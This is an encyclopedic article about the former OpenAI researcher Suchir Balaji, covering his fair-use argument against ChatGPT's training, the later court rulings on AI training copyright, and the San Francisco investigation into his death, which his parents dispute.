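# Suchir Balaji: his copyright case against OpenAI and the San Francisco investigation into his death

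## Who Suchir Balaji was and how he came to criticise OpenAI

Suchir Balaji (1998–2024) was an American artificial intelligence researcher who worked for nearly four years at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He resigned in August 2024 and that October argued publicly that OpenAI had broken US copyright law by training ChatGPT on other people's work without permission. On 26 November 2024 police found him dead of a gunshot wound in his San Francisco apartment. He was 26. San Francisco's Office of the Chief Medical Examiner (OCME) ruled the death a suicide, and the San Francisco Police Department (SFPD) found no evidence of foul play. His parents, Poornima Ramarao and Balaji Ramamurthy, reject the ruling and believe someone killed him.

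News accounts have often treated the copyright argument and the death as one story, partly because lawyers for The New York Times named Balaji in a court filing eight days before police found him dead. The filing was part of the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Many reports then described him as a witness in the case, which overstates what the lawyers had asked for.

### Berkeley, WebGPT and the training data

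Balaji grew up in Cupertino, California, and was writing programs by the age of 11. According to Garfinkle and Schwartz (2025), in *An OpenAI whistleblower was found dead in his apartment*, the fullest published account of his life, he spent a year as a software engineer at the question-and-answer website Quora before university. He then studied computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. O'Brien (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI whistleblower found dead at home aged 26*, that he first came to OpenAI as a summer intern in 2018. He spent part of 2019 as an intern at another AI company, Scale AI. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, recruited him for a full-time job, which he started in late 2020.

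Balaji told The New York Times that he had initially thought AI could cure diseases and stop ageing (Ma, 2024, *OpenAI whistleblower found dead in San Francisco apartment*).

Balaji's most prominent research credit is for WebGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) lists him as one of three equal first authors and credits those three and Schulman with jointly leading the project. The team gave GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll, and save passages as references. It then wrote an answer from those passages.

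The model first learned to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the same browser to answer questions. The team also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which people picked the better of two answers, and used most of them to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT drafted 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the second model scored highest. Human judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. Schulman later wrote of Balaji that the project "wouldn't have succeeded without him".

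WebGPT was designed to use other people's web pages to answer questions that members of the public had asked one another on Reddit. To test the model fairly, the researchers removed Reddit and Quora from the search results so that it could not copy ready-made answers. Balaji later complained about the same kind of product, one that can give people an answer they would otherwise have gone to a website to find.

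He moved on to gathering and organising the enormous collections of online text and other media that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, a later model behind ChatGPT. At the time he thought of this as research and did not expect it to lead to a commercial chatbot. PetaPixel's *Former OpenAI Employee Condemns the Company's Data Scraping Practices* (2024) quotes him telling the Times, "With a research project, you can, generally speaking, train on any data."

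### Why he resigned

Balaji told the Times that he quit over copyright, but he had other reasons too. He told O'Brien that he had grown disillusioned gradually, especially after OpenAI's board fired and then rehired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The departure of Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and one of Balaji's mentors, gave him another reason to leave. He also worried about how OpenAI was releasing products that stated falsehoods.

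Schulman remembered that Balaji doubted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans, was as close as his colleagues seemed to believe, and that he was interested in doing a doctorate to pursue less fashionable ideas. Friends who spoke to Garfinkle and Schwartz recalled him complaining that OpenAI put selling software ahead of research. He joked that AGI stood for "adjusted gross income". These friends did not recall him raising copyright.

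That last point is weaker evidence than it looks, because Balaji kept his plans to himself. Neither his parents nor the friends Garfinkle and Schwartz interviewed knew he meant to go public. His own explanation is also consistent with the other accounts. He told O'Brien that he had a "bag of issues" with the company and was concentrating on copyright because it was the one "actually possible to do something about".

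His view of copyright changed because of his data work and ChatGPT's commercial success, and more sharply once newspapers, novelists and others began to sue AI companies. According to the news site Futurism's summary of the Times interview, he thought mass copying from the web stopped qualifying for legal protection once OpenAI's products became so heavily commercial.

Balaji left OpenAI in August 2024, about three months before he died. His homepage, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *OpenAI Whistleblower Found Dead*, lists him at OpenAI "from 2020-2024", and Schulman recalled that they left on the same day that August and had dinner with colleagues that night. Some accounts wrongly give the year he left as 2022, as the blog post *Suchir Balaji asks* does, or describe him as an OpenAI employee when he died. After leaving, he advised at least one AI start-up and worked on his own projects.

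### The Times interview and OpenAI's reply

The New York Times published its article on 23 October 2024, after the reporter Cade Metz interviewed Balaji several times. Balaji said that OpenAI's use of copyrighted data broke the law and that chatbots such as ChatGPT were damaging the internet by hurting the businesses and people whose material was used to build them. "If you believe what I believe, you have to just leave the company," he said.

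Balaji's objection was partly moral. He told the Associated Press later that month that he thought it was wrong to build a model from people's work and then use it to compete with them. He knew that most AI researchers disagreed with him, since they were used to taking data from the internet, but he thought they would have to change.

On the day of the Times article he also posted an essay, Balaji (2024), *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?*, which set out the legal argument in his own words. Fair use is the US legal defence that permits some copying without permission. A court decides it case by case, weighing four factors that Congress wrote into Section 107 of the Copyright Act:

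1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. A transformative use, one whose purpose or character differs from the original's, counts towards fair use.
2. The nature of the copied work. Creative works get stronger protection than factual ones.
3. How much of the work the copier took, and how important that part was.
4. The effect on the market for the work. Market substitution, where a new product takes sales or audience by serving the same need, counts against fair use.

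Balaji concluded that none of the four fair use factors seemed to favour ChatGPT. He added that similar arguments would apply to many other generative AI products.

OpenAI disputed the claim, telling the Times that it built its models with publicly available data, in keeping with fair use and widely accepted legal precedents. It called the principle "fair to creators, necessary for innovators, and critical for U.S. competitiveness". The same wording appears in the company's online response to the Times's lawsuit, according to the trade publication Legal Dive, so OpenAI was repeating its standing legal position and did not address Balaji's particular analysis. A newspaper article that anyone can open in a browser is normally still under copyright, so the fact that it is publicly available does not settle whether copying it for training is fair use.

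A few months earlier, nine OpenAI employees had gone to the Times with allegations of recklessness and weak safety procedures inside the company. Balaji, as Garfinkle and Schwartz note, disclosed no previously unknown inside information, so some people object to calling him a whistleblower. He offered first-hand experience of assembling training data and an opinion about the law.

### What the November 2024 filing made him

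The Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that the companies had used millions of its articles without permission. By the autumn of 2024 the case was in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. On 18 November the newspaper's lawyers wrote to the court that Balaji would have "unique and relevant documents" supporting their allegation that the infringement was willful, meaning intentional or reckless. Willfulness can raise the damages, the law professor Colleen Chien told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED.

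The letter was a request to add custodians, people whose files are to be searched for relevant documents. Legal Dive reported that the Times asked the magistrate judge to approve four more custodians, including Balaji, after an earlier request for eight others, for a total of 12. The earlier eight included Sutskever and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap. The Star's *OpenAI whistleblower found dead in San Francisco apartment* (2024) likewise put Balaji among at least 12 people named in the Times's filings.

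An order from three weeks earlier illustrates the role. In *Authors Guild, et al. v. OpenAI Inc., et al*, Magistrate Judge Wang (2024) addressed a dispute over whether to add other custodians to "Defendants' document search, review, and production". She told the companies to run an agreed set of search terms over the disputed custodians' files, report how many documents matched, and then discuss with the other side whether they would hand any over. For the custodians already agreed, she capped the matches at about 500,000.

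By that description, the companies searched files available to them, so OpenAI would have searched Balaji's work documents. His death did not by itself make those documents unavailable, but the lawsuit lost any testimony he might have given.

The phrase "unique and relevant" came from lawyers, who use such language to justify adding a custodian, and was not a judge's assessment of what Balaji knew. In a parallel case against OpenAI, the plaintiffs argued that another employee should become a custodian because that person probably had "unique and relevant information", according to a February 2025 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

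Several news accounts went further than the filing. KQED wrote that Balaji died a week after being "named as a witness", and Garfinkle and Schwartz also say the Times named him as one. O'Brien more carefully wrote that the lawyers named him as someone who might have relevant documents, and that he had not given a deposition (sworn questioning before trial). Lawyers for a group of book authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, were also seeking his records.

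Balaji had told O'Brien that he would "try to testify" in the strongest copyright cases, and he considered the Times's suit the most serious of them. He was a proposed custodian and a possible witness, but he was not scheduled to testify, and the case was far from trial. Lawyers were still taking depositions in April 2026, according to the case summary in Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al*.

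### Who decides what about a death

Two city agencies dealt with Balaji's death, and they had different jobs. The OCME determines the cause of death, which is the injury or disease that killed the person, and the manner of death, which is the official category the death falls into. There are five:

- Natural: disease or ageing caused the death.
- Accident: an injury caused it, and nobody intended harm.
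- Suicide: the person caused it deliberately.
- Homicide: another person's act caused it, whether or not that act was a crime.
- Undetermined: the evidence does not support one category over the others.

The SFPD investigates whether anyone committed a crime, but in practice its work and the medical examiner's depend on each other. When KQED asked the police about the case in January 2025, a representative called the medical examiner's office the lead agency. Ramarao told KQED that each office had said the other was investigating, and that the homicide unit had said it would not get involved unless the medical examiner gave it a reason. If her account is right, an early view at the medical examiner's office that a death is a suicide can strongly influence whether homicide detectives look at it at all.

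The agencies explained their conclusions in a four-page letter to the family's lawyers on 14 February 2025 (the joint letter). Schwartz and Garfinkle (2025) reported on the letter in *San Francisco police officially rule OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji's death a suicide*. The headline attributes the ruling to the police, but the OCME ruled the death a suicide, and the SFPD decided to close the criminal investigation.

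### Timeline, August 2024 to February 2025

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| August 2024 | Balaji resigns from OpenAI. |
| 23 October 2024 | The New York Times publishes its interview with him, and he posts his essay on fair use. |
| 18 November 2024 | The Times's lawyers ask the court to add him as a custodian. |
| 22 November 2024 | He returns from a hiking trip with friends and speaks to his father by phone, the last contact his parents describe. |
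| 26 November 2024 | Police find him dead in his apartment. |
| 13 December 2024 | The San Jose Mercury News breaks the news of his death. |
| Mid-December 2024 | The forensic pathologist Joseph Cohen carries out a private autopsy for the parents. |
| 31 January 2025 | The parents sue to obtain the full police report. |
| 14 February 2025 | The OCME and SFPD send the joint letter. The OCME's finding is suicide, and the police close the case. |

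## Why Balaji thought ChatGPT's training was not fair use

Balaji began his essay of 23 October 2024 by conceding that generative models rarely produce text substantially similar to anything they trained on. The possible infringement lies in the copies a company makes to train them. Whether fair use excuses those copies depends partly on how the finished product affects the market for the copied works. Balaji thought market harm (the fourth factor) and purpose (the first) usually matter most, so he discussed them before the second and third.

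### Market harm

OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data, so Balaji could not measure the harm to each source. He looked instead at websites that had suffered since ChatGPT appeared. His main evidence was a study, *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, which found that traffic to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by about 12% after ChatGPT's release. People also posted fewer questions per topic. The average age of the accounts asking them rose, which suggests that newer members were leaving or never joining. The researchers found no similar fall in activity on Reddit. Balaji's other example was Chegg, a homework-help company whose shares dropped 40% after it reported that ChatGPT was hurting its growth.

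This is decent evidence that ChatGPT draws people away from some websites, but weaker evidence that copying those websites caused the loss. Balaji said he was not claiming that ChatGPT had trained on either site. A chatbot that had learned programming only from official manuals might have taken many of the same visitors. The copyright in a Stack Overflow answer also generally belongs to the volunteer who wrote it, who was not selling it.

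He also counted lost licence fees as harm. AI developers had signed deals to train on material from Stack Overflow, Reddit, the Associated Press and News Corp, among others. Because this market exists, he argued, a company that trains without a licence deprives the copyright holder of income. But nobody owes a fee for fair use, so the missing fee seems to count as harm only if the training was not fair use.

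American courts have a partial answer to that circularity. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the federal appeals court that covers New York counted lost fees against a company whose researchers photocopied journal articles, because publishers already had a workable way of selling permission. The precedent binds the New York judge hearing the main suits against OpenAI, and it is cited on both sides of the licensing question in amicus briefs (submissions from non-parties). The Copyright Alliance (2026), a rights holders' group, argues that robust licensing markets for AI training exist. Matthew Sag (2026), a law professor, answers that copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses. He adds that companies sign some licensing deals to get access or avoid litigation, and that licensing at internet scale is impossible.

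### Purpose and substitution

A bad review can hurt a book's sales and still be fair use, because nobody reads the review as a replacement for the book. Balaji traced this idea to *Folsom v. Marsh*, an 1841 case about a writer who copied parts of a biography of George Washington into a new one. The court contrasted quoting to criticise with quoting to "supersede the use of the original work".

He then turned to two modern cases. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the New York appeals court let Google scan whole books because its search index and short snippets had a new purpose and didn't give readers a significant substitute for the books. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against the foundation for licensing a Warhol portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine. Warhol had based the portrait on a photographer's picture. The justices held that if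 a copy shares the original's purpose and is commercial, the first factor probably weighs against fair use unless the copier has some other justification.

ChatGPT is clearly commercial. Balaji thought it was hard to state the purpose of such a broad product, or of the whole internet, so he asked whether ChatGPT's harm comes from producing substitutes. His example was a programmer who wants to know why a computer adds 0.1 and 0.2 and gets 0.30000000000000004. The programmer can search Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. The two answers are worded differently but serve the same purpose, so Stack Overflow loses a visit if the programmer asks ChatGPT. He regarded substitution as a matter of degree, since a general explanation of floating-point numbers would also answer the question for a reader willing to think it through.

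The example is convincing as economics but has a gap as copyright law, because copyright protects an explanation of floating-point arithmetic and not the arithmetic itself. In the Google Books opinion that Balaji quoted, the judges imagined a student who learns from a snippet what year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio and so never buys the book. They held that such a lost sale does not count, because the student took only a fact. Much of what people ask ChatGPT is similar. Balaji's argument is stronger for novels, essays and journalism, where readers want the writing as well as the information.

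Others have reached his conclusion on the first factor with a different argument. Copyhype's *Not That Kind of Transformation* (2025) argues that a use is transformative only if it relates back to the original and offers new insight into it, as criticism does, and that generative AI fails this test however novel the technology is.

Balaji wrote only one paragraph about the second factor, the nature of the copied work. He thought it was unlikely to help OpenAI much, because the internet mixes creative and factual writing and copyright protects most of it to some degree.

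### Measuring how much a model takes

For the third factor, the amount of the work used, Balaji offered a formula, which is unusual in a copyright argument. He thought the factor could refer to what goes into the model, in which case OpenAI used entire works, or to what comes out, in which case the amount looks close to zero because ChatGPT almost never reproduces a work. He considered the second reading too generous because copyright protects an author's creative choices as well as the exact words. Information theory offers a way to count those choices.

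The basic quantity is entropy, the average information in a source, measured in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Text has zero entropy if a reader can always predict what comes next. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that typical English has an entropy of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character.

Let X be the training data and Y the model's outputs, with entropies H(X) and H(Y). H(Y|X) is the entropy left in the outputs once the training data is fixed, which amounts to the randomness of the trained model. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the information that X and Y share. Balaji divided it by the information in the training data to get the relative mutual information (RMI):

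RMI(X;Y) = I(X;Y) / H(X) = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(X)

A researcher can estimate H(Y|X) fairly easily by running the model and recording how uncertain its predictions are at each step. Estimating H(X) is hard but possible. H(Y) cannot be estimated, because it describes the outputs of models trained on every dataset the company might have used instead.

Balaji got round this by assuming that H(Y) is at least as large as H(X). A model that fits its training data perfectly has outputs as varied as the data, he reasoned, and so does one that memorises. A model that fits badly may add noise, which pushes H(Y) up. Under that assumption, putting H(X) in place of H(Y) can only make the result smaller, and this gives a lower bound:

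RMI(X;Y) ≥ (H(X) − H(Y|X)) / H(X) = 1 − H(Y|X) / H(X)

The more predictable the model's text, the larger the share of information it must have taken from the training data.

Balaji applied the bound to a few ChatGPT answers and estimated that 73% to 94% of the output corresponded to information in the training data. He used a figure of 0.95 bits per character for English, the midpoint of Shannon's range. On that figure, his percentages imply outputs of about 0.26 and 0.06 bits per character, since 1 − 0.26/0.95 is about 0.73 and 1 − 0.06/0.95 is about 0.94. The result depends on the value chosen for English, though not enough to overturn it:

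| Assumed entropy of English (bits per character) | Lower bound for output at 0.26 bits | Lower bound for output at 0.06 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 57% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 73% | 94% |
| 1.3 | 80% | 95% |

These are rates per character. They do not mean that ChatGPT copied 73% of its words, or that a short answer contains 73% of the training data.

### Why ChatGPT's text is so predictable

Balaji thought a model's outputs have lower entropy than its training data because of how companies train and run their models. The mathematics does not require this. Random text is more likely to be incoherent or false, so developers favour methods that reduce randomness.

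Repetition in training is one reason a model's output can draw heavily on its source. Balaji fine-tuned GPT-2, an older, much smaller OpenAI model, on some of Shakespeare's works and prompted it with "First Citizen:". After training on each passage once, the model produced high-entropy text that was new but made little sense. After five repetitions, it mixed memorised passages with new ones, and after ten it reproduced the opening of *Coriolanus* from memory. The result at five repetitions matters most to his argument because it shows that a model can draw heavily on its source without reproducing it in full. The test shows how this can happen in a small model, but not how often OpenAI repeated any given document when it trained ChatGPT.

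For ChatGPT, Balaji thought the main cause was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers adjust a trained model towards answers that people rate highly. One aim is to reduce hallucinations, the false statements a model makes up, which he thought were often caused by randomness in choosing words. He wrote that a model with zero entropy could easily avoid hallucinating, but would basically be a retrieval database for its training data. He noted that ChatGPT told its jokes almost deterministically and concluded that it had memorised them.

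### Problems with the calculation

The assumption about H(Y) is the weak point. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France. A model trained on any sensible collection of text will answer "Paris", so the answer has almost no entropy and the bound comes out near 100%. But because every dataset leads to the same answer, H(Y) and the true mutual information are also close to zero. Balaji's definition of RMI handles this case correctly, but his lower bound doesn't, because it uses the entropy of English in general instead of the entropy of answers to one narrow question.

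Copyright law also gives such text little protection. It does not cover facts, and under the merger doctrine it does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Such wording can fairly be described as low-entropy, so the bound is highest for some of the text that copyright protects least.

Balaji partly recognised this problem, warning that his percentages could be too high if RLHF makes H(Y) smaller than H(X). For example, RLHF might push models towards the same bland style whatever they trained on, lowering H(Y) to 0.5 bits. With English at 0.95 bits and outputs at 0.26, the RMI would then be (0.5 − 0.26)/0.95, or about 25%, instead of the 73% given by the bound. The 0.5 is hypothetical, and nobody knows the real figure. But RLHF was also Balaji's main explanation for the low entropy behind his high percentages, so it is the most likely source of error in them.

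Balaji's use of RMI also doesn't match the legal test. Under Section 107, courts consider how much the copier used "in relation to the copyrighted work as a whole". Balaji introduced RMI with X as a single original work, then used X for an entire training dataset. A novelist who sues has to show how the novel itself was used, but an answer may draw almost entirely on the dataset while taking almost nothing from any one author.

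Balaji called his estimate "a pretty rough analysis" and said exact measurement was an open research question. He only needed to show that the amount taken was more than trivial, because then even the generous reading of the third factor would not clearly support fair use. Memorised passages are enough to make that plausible for some works, and the percentages strengthen his argument much less than their precision suggests.

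There seems to be no detailed published critique of the RMI estimate. The blog post *Suchir Balaji asks* praised him for having "done the homework" and described his essay as a claimed proof, though Balaji's own conclusion was more cautious. Legal scholars have made a related argument without the mathematics. *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use* (Charlesworth, 2025) disputes the AI companies' position that a model learns only uncopyrightable information about the works it trains on.

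### How courts have ruled since

When Balaji wrote, no US court had decided whether training a generative model was fair use. Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on the question within days of each other in June 2025, both in favor of the AI company. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's use of books to train its Claude models was highly transformative. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against 13 authors, but largely because the authors had brought too little evidence of market harm. The next month, the law professor Edward Lee (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that the question had divided federal judges.

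Part of that division came from a third case, about a start-up called Ross Intelligence. Ross had trained a rival search engine on headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Headnotes are short summaries of points of law written by Westlaw's editors. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected Ross's fair use defence. He found that the first and fourth factors favoured Thomson Reuters and the second and third favoured Ross, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*.

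| Factor | Balaji on ChatGPT | *Bartz* (training) | *Kadrey* | *Ross* (trial court) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Purpose | Against fair use | For | For | Against |
| 2. Nature of the work | Unlikely to help much | Against | Against | For |
| 3. Amount used | Not clearly for | For | For | For |
| 4. Market harm | Against | For | For, on the evidence presented | Against |

Balaji's argument fared worst on the third factor, which all three trial judges decided in favour of the defendant. Alsup and Chhabria accepted that a company may need to copy whole books for a transformative purpose. Bibas looked at what reached the public, and Ross's users never saw a headnote. None of the judges measured the information shared between training data and outputs.

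The two San Francisco judges disagreed sharply on market harm. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. Chhabria thought the comparison was wrong, because one company's model can produce huge amounts of competing text with very little human effort. He called this market dilution, and thought it would often defeat fair use if authors proved it. Like Balaji, he thought a new text could harm the market for an older one without closely resembling it.

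Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the argument about lost licence fees, holding that authors have no right to a market in licences for this kind of training. Chhabria reasoned that the argument was circular. Sag (2025) notes in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* that Bibas had earlier ruled the other way, holding that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough.

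The judges also had to consider how the companies obtained their copies, which Balaji left out. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains that Alsup considered training separately from Anthropic's storage of pirated books in a central library. He refused to excuse the pirated library. Anthropic settled those claims for $1.5 billion, and the settlement won final approval in July 2026, according to Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. This was the costliest claim against an AI company in these cases, and Balaji's essay would not have helped anyone make it. Chhabria treated Meta's downloads from pirate sites as a step towards training, and they did not change the result.

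The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the *Ross* decision on 29 September 2026. It was the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that a contractor had produced about 25,000 training memos for Ross and based many of the memos' questions on headnotes. Ross's search engine answered users' questions with passages from judges' opinions, which are free of copyright. Ross advertised itself against Westlaw, and some law firms switched to Ross.

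The appeal judges called this "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which Ross had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and aimed to compete directly. Of all the rulings so far, this one best supports Balaji's argument, because Ross lost for competing with the source even though its product never showed users the material it had copied. If other courts follow that reasoning, someone making Balaji's case can rely on substitution without using RMI.

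But Montgomery-Reeves also pointed out that Ross's tool was not generative. Ross copied from one company to build a replacement for that company's product, and ChatGPT has no single rival of that kind. Writing for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) expects the court's reasoning to apply to generative AI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine and so protected short summaries that could be written in only a few ways.

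### The cases against OpenAI

None of these decisions binds Judge Sidney Stein, who is overseeing the main OpenAI cases in Manhattan. A judicial panel sent him a dozen similar suits in April 2025, including suits by The New York Times and the Authors Guild. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide fair use and related claims without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 amicus briefs (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). He had not ruled by mid-November.

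OpenAI and Microsoft tell Stein that their models learn from works without reproducing them. The publishers say the companies copied works without a license and made competing products from them, which is essentially Balaji's position. The US government has sided with the companies, arguing that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

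Stein may also have to separate training from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot fetches web pages and uses them to write an answer. Balaji's essay did not cover this practice, though WebGPT, the project he had worked on at OpenAI, was an early example of it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers is likely not, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

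On 23 October 2026, two years to the day after Balaji posted his essay, the news publishers argued in a 76-page brief that neither practice is fair use. It is unclear whether they or any other party have relied on the essay or on documents from his files. The public version of the brief is redacted and the full text is under seal, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

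## What the medical examiner and police found, and what the family disputes

The city released its evidence on 14 February 2025. The San Francisco Office of the Chief Medical Examiner's *Cause and Manner of Death Report* runs to 13 pages and contains an investigator's observations at the apartment, the autopsy record and the laboratory results. A joint letter signed by Bill Scott, then the police chief, and David Serrano Sewell, the office's executive director, adds the police evidence. The evidence about who could have entered the apartment matters most. Many of the other findings are consistent with suicide but do little to rule out homicide.

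Anyone in the United States who is struggling, or worried about someone else, can call or text 988, the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline.

### The date of death and the partial autopsy

Paramedics pronounced Balaji dead at 1:20 pm on 26 November 2024, which is his official date of death. He had probably died earlier. His last text to his mother was on 22 November, and the investigator noted moderate decomposition. The medical examiner's office did not estimate a time of death.

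News accounts have sometimes implied a date of death without saying that it is uncertain. *The Death of an AI Whistleblower* (Silverman, 2026) places Balaji's phone call with his father on the day before Balaji died. His parents date that call to 22 November, which would make the date of death the 23rd. The uncertainty also affects the police evidence, because a finding that nobody else entered the apartment holds only for the period the police checked.

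The parents object to how quickly the city concluded that the death was a suicide. According to *What Really Happened to Suchir Balaji?* (Sampath, 2025), police had declared it a suicide by 4 pm that day. The OCME received the body at 4:12 pm, and a pathologist examined it the next morning. If Sampath's timing is right, the police reached their conclusion before any medical examination. The formal ruling came 11 weeks later, after the laboratory tests.

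The autopsy was partial. The pathologist examined the outside of the body, took a CT scan, recovered the bullet, and collected blood and urine, but "deferred" the rest of the internal examination and sent no tissue for microscopic study. The examination was enough to establish the cause of death, but a fuller one would have been more likely to find a small injury beneath the skin.

### Who could have entered the apartment

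The fourth-floor apartment had one entrance, and its deadbolt was engaged when the building manager, paramedics and police went in for a welfare check. The OCME investigator saw no sign of forced entry or disturbance. The windows had devices that limited their opening to about four inches. Silverman reports that Ramamurthy has posted about a window that an assassin could have used. The devices make that route unlikely unless someone had tampered with them, which no published evidence suggests.

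Someone with a key can usually lock a deadbolt from outside, so the locked deadbolt alone does not rule out another person's involvement. The investigator found the apartment's key at the scene and confirmed that it fit. This makes it less likely that someone else locked the door and left, though the report does not account for other copies of the key.

The building's camera records and key-fob records, which log each use of an electronic door tag, therefore matter more than the lock. Scott and Serrano Sewell wrote that these records confirmed nobody else entered the apartment in the period when Balaji died, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Whistleblower’s Death Ruled a Suicide by Autopsy Report* (2025). They concluded that the facts together "support that Mr Balaji was alone at the time of the incident".

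Ramarao replied on X the next day that police "have never retrieved CCTV footage from leasing office", NDTV reported. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because officers could have watched footage without taking a copy or obtained it from someone else. The parents also say a surveillance camera was disabled. The OCME report does not mention cameras or key fobs, so at first the joint letter was the public's only source for that evidence.

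Reporters at the San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet, reviewed key-fob records and police body-camera footage for an investigation published in January 2026. Hoodline's *New Evidence Rattles OpenAI Whistleblower Death Story In San Francisco* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of their work, says the fob data and surveillance showed no sign that anyone else entered during the critical window.

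This is the best evidence against the parents' theory, though a fob log cannot identify someone who follows another person through a door, and a camera covers only the area it points at. But anyone who believes a killer was in the apartment has to explain how that person got in and out without appearing in the records and left the deadbolt locked. The parents have not publicly given an explanation that fits all of this. They are still fighting the building's owner in court over the footage.

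### The gun

The pistol belonged to Balaji, but the two official documents give different dates for its purchase. The OCME report dates the purchase and registration to 4 January 2024, while the joint letter, as quoted by India Currents, gives January 2023. The more exact OCME date is probably correct. The OCME report also contains two different apartment numbers for him. These errors don't change the conclusion, but they won't reassure his parents, who already think the investigation was careless.

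Balaji's parents believe he bought the gun for protection around the time he stopped working at OpenAI, according to NewsNation's *Family of dead AI whistleblower Suchir Balaji speaks out*. Both official dates for the purchase are at least seven months before he resigned. That gap counts against the parents' timing, and it also makes the purchase poor evidence that he was already planning to end his life.

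Police told the OCME that marks on the bullet matched the pistol's barrel, that Balaji's DNA was on the pistol, and that both of his hands had gunshot residue. The bullet match identifies the gun but not who fired it. A person's DNA is likely to be on a gun he owns, and residue can settle on anyone close to a gun when it goes off. All three findings would be expected if Balaji fired the shot, but they could also occur if someone else fired his gun at close range.

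In May 2026, Balaji's parents said that new findings, including some about ballistics, were still emerging (Wang, 2026, *Parents of OpenAI whistleblower intensify dispute over suicide ruling*). They did not describe the findings in that article.

### The bullet's path and the reported bruise

The OCME pathologist recorded a single gunshot wound to Balaji's head. The bullet had travelled from front to back and downwards. The pathologist recorded no other injuries, and the lack of any on Balaji's hands is some evidence against a fight.

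The parents' own pathologist, Joseph Cohen, examined the body in mid-December. The most detailed public description of his findings is second-hand, in *Suchir Balaji and the cost of being an OpenAI whistleblower*, a blog post by WeMoral, a company that sells whistleblowing software. According to the post, Cohen found that the bullet travelled downwards and slightly to the right, which he considered odd for a self-inflicted shot. He also reported a bruise on the back of the head that he thought was consistent with a blow struck before the shot.

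Cohen and the OCME seem to agree about the bullet's path, because the measurements in the official report also show it running downwards and slightly to the right, but they disagree about what it means. Kevin Rooney, then the parents' lawyer, told NewsNation that it was an odd angle for a person to shoot himself but "not impossible". That seems fair. An unusual angle makes suicide somewhat less likely, but it is hard to say by how much without figures on how often it occurs in suicides and in homicides.

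The bruise would be more important if Cohen is right, because a blow before the shot would suggest that someone else was there. There are other possible explanations. Balaji was lying on his back, so he might have hit his head as he fell. Blood also settles in the lowest parts of a body after death, and the discoloration can look like a bruise. The first pathologist had cut into the back of the neck to recover the bullet, and Cohen examined the body two to three weeks later.

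Examining the tissue under a microscope can help a pathologist tell a bruise from these changes. The OCME did not do this, and Cohen's report is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether he did. The official examination was too limited to rule out the bruise. WeMoral notes that the family's lawyer said the private autopsy raised questions but did not call it proof of murder.

The distance of the shot is also somewhat uncertain, and the official report does not estimate it. Soot on the skin is a sign that a gun was very close. The OCME pathologist saw no obvious soot but noted that decomposition may have hidden it. The shape of the wound is typical of a shot at contact range.

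### Blood, hair and signs of a struggle

Ramarao told KQED that the apartment was disorganised, with blood in several places. She asked the leasing office not to clean it. The parents believe that blood and hair from the apartment point to a possible struggle. They commissioned a bloodstain pattern analysis, in which an examiner tries to work out how stains got there from their shape and position. They also sent a hair sample for testing, according to Futurism. No result appears to be public.

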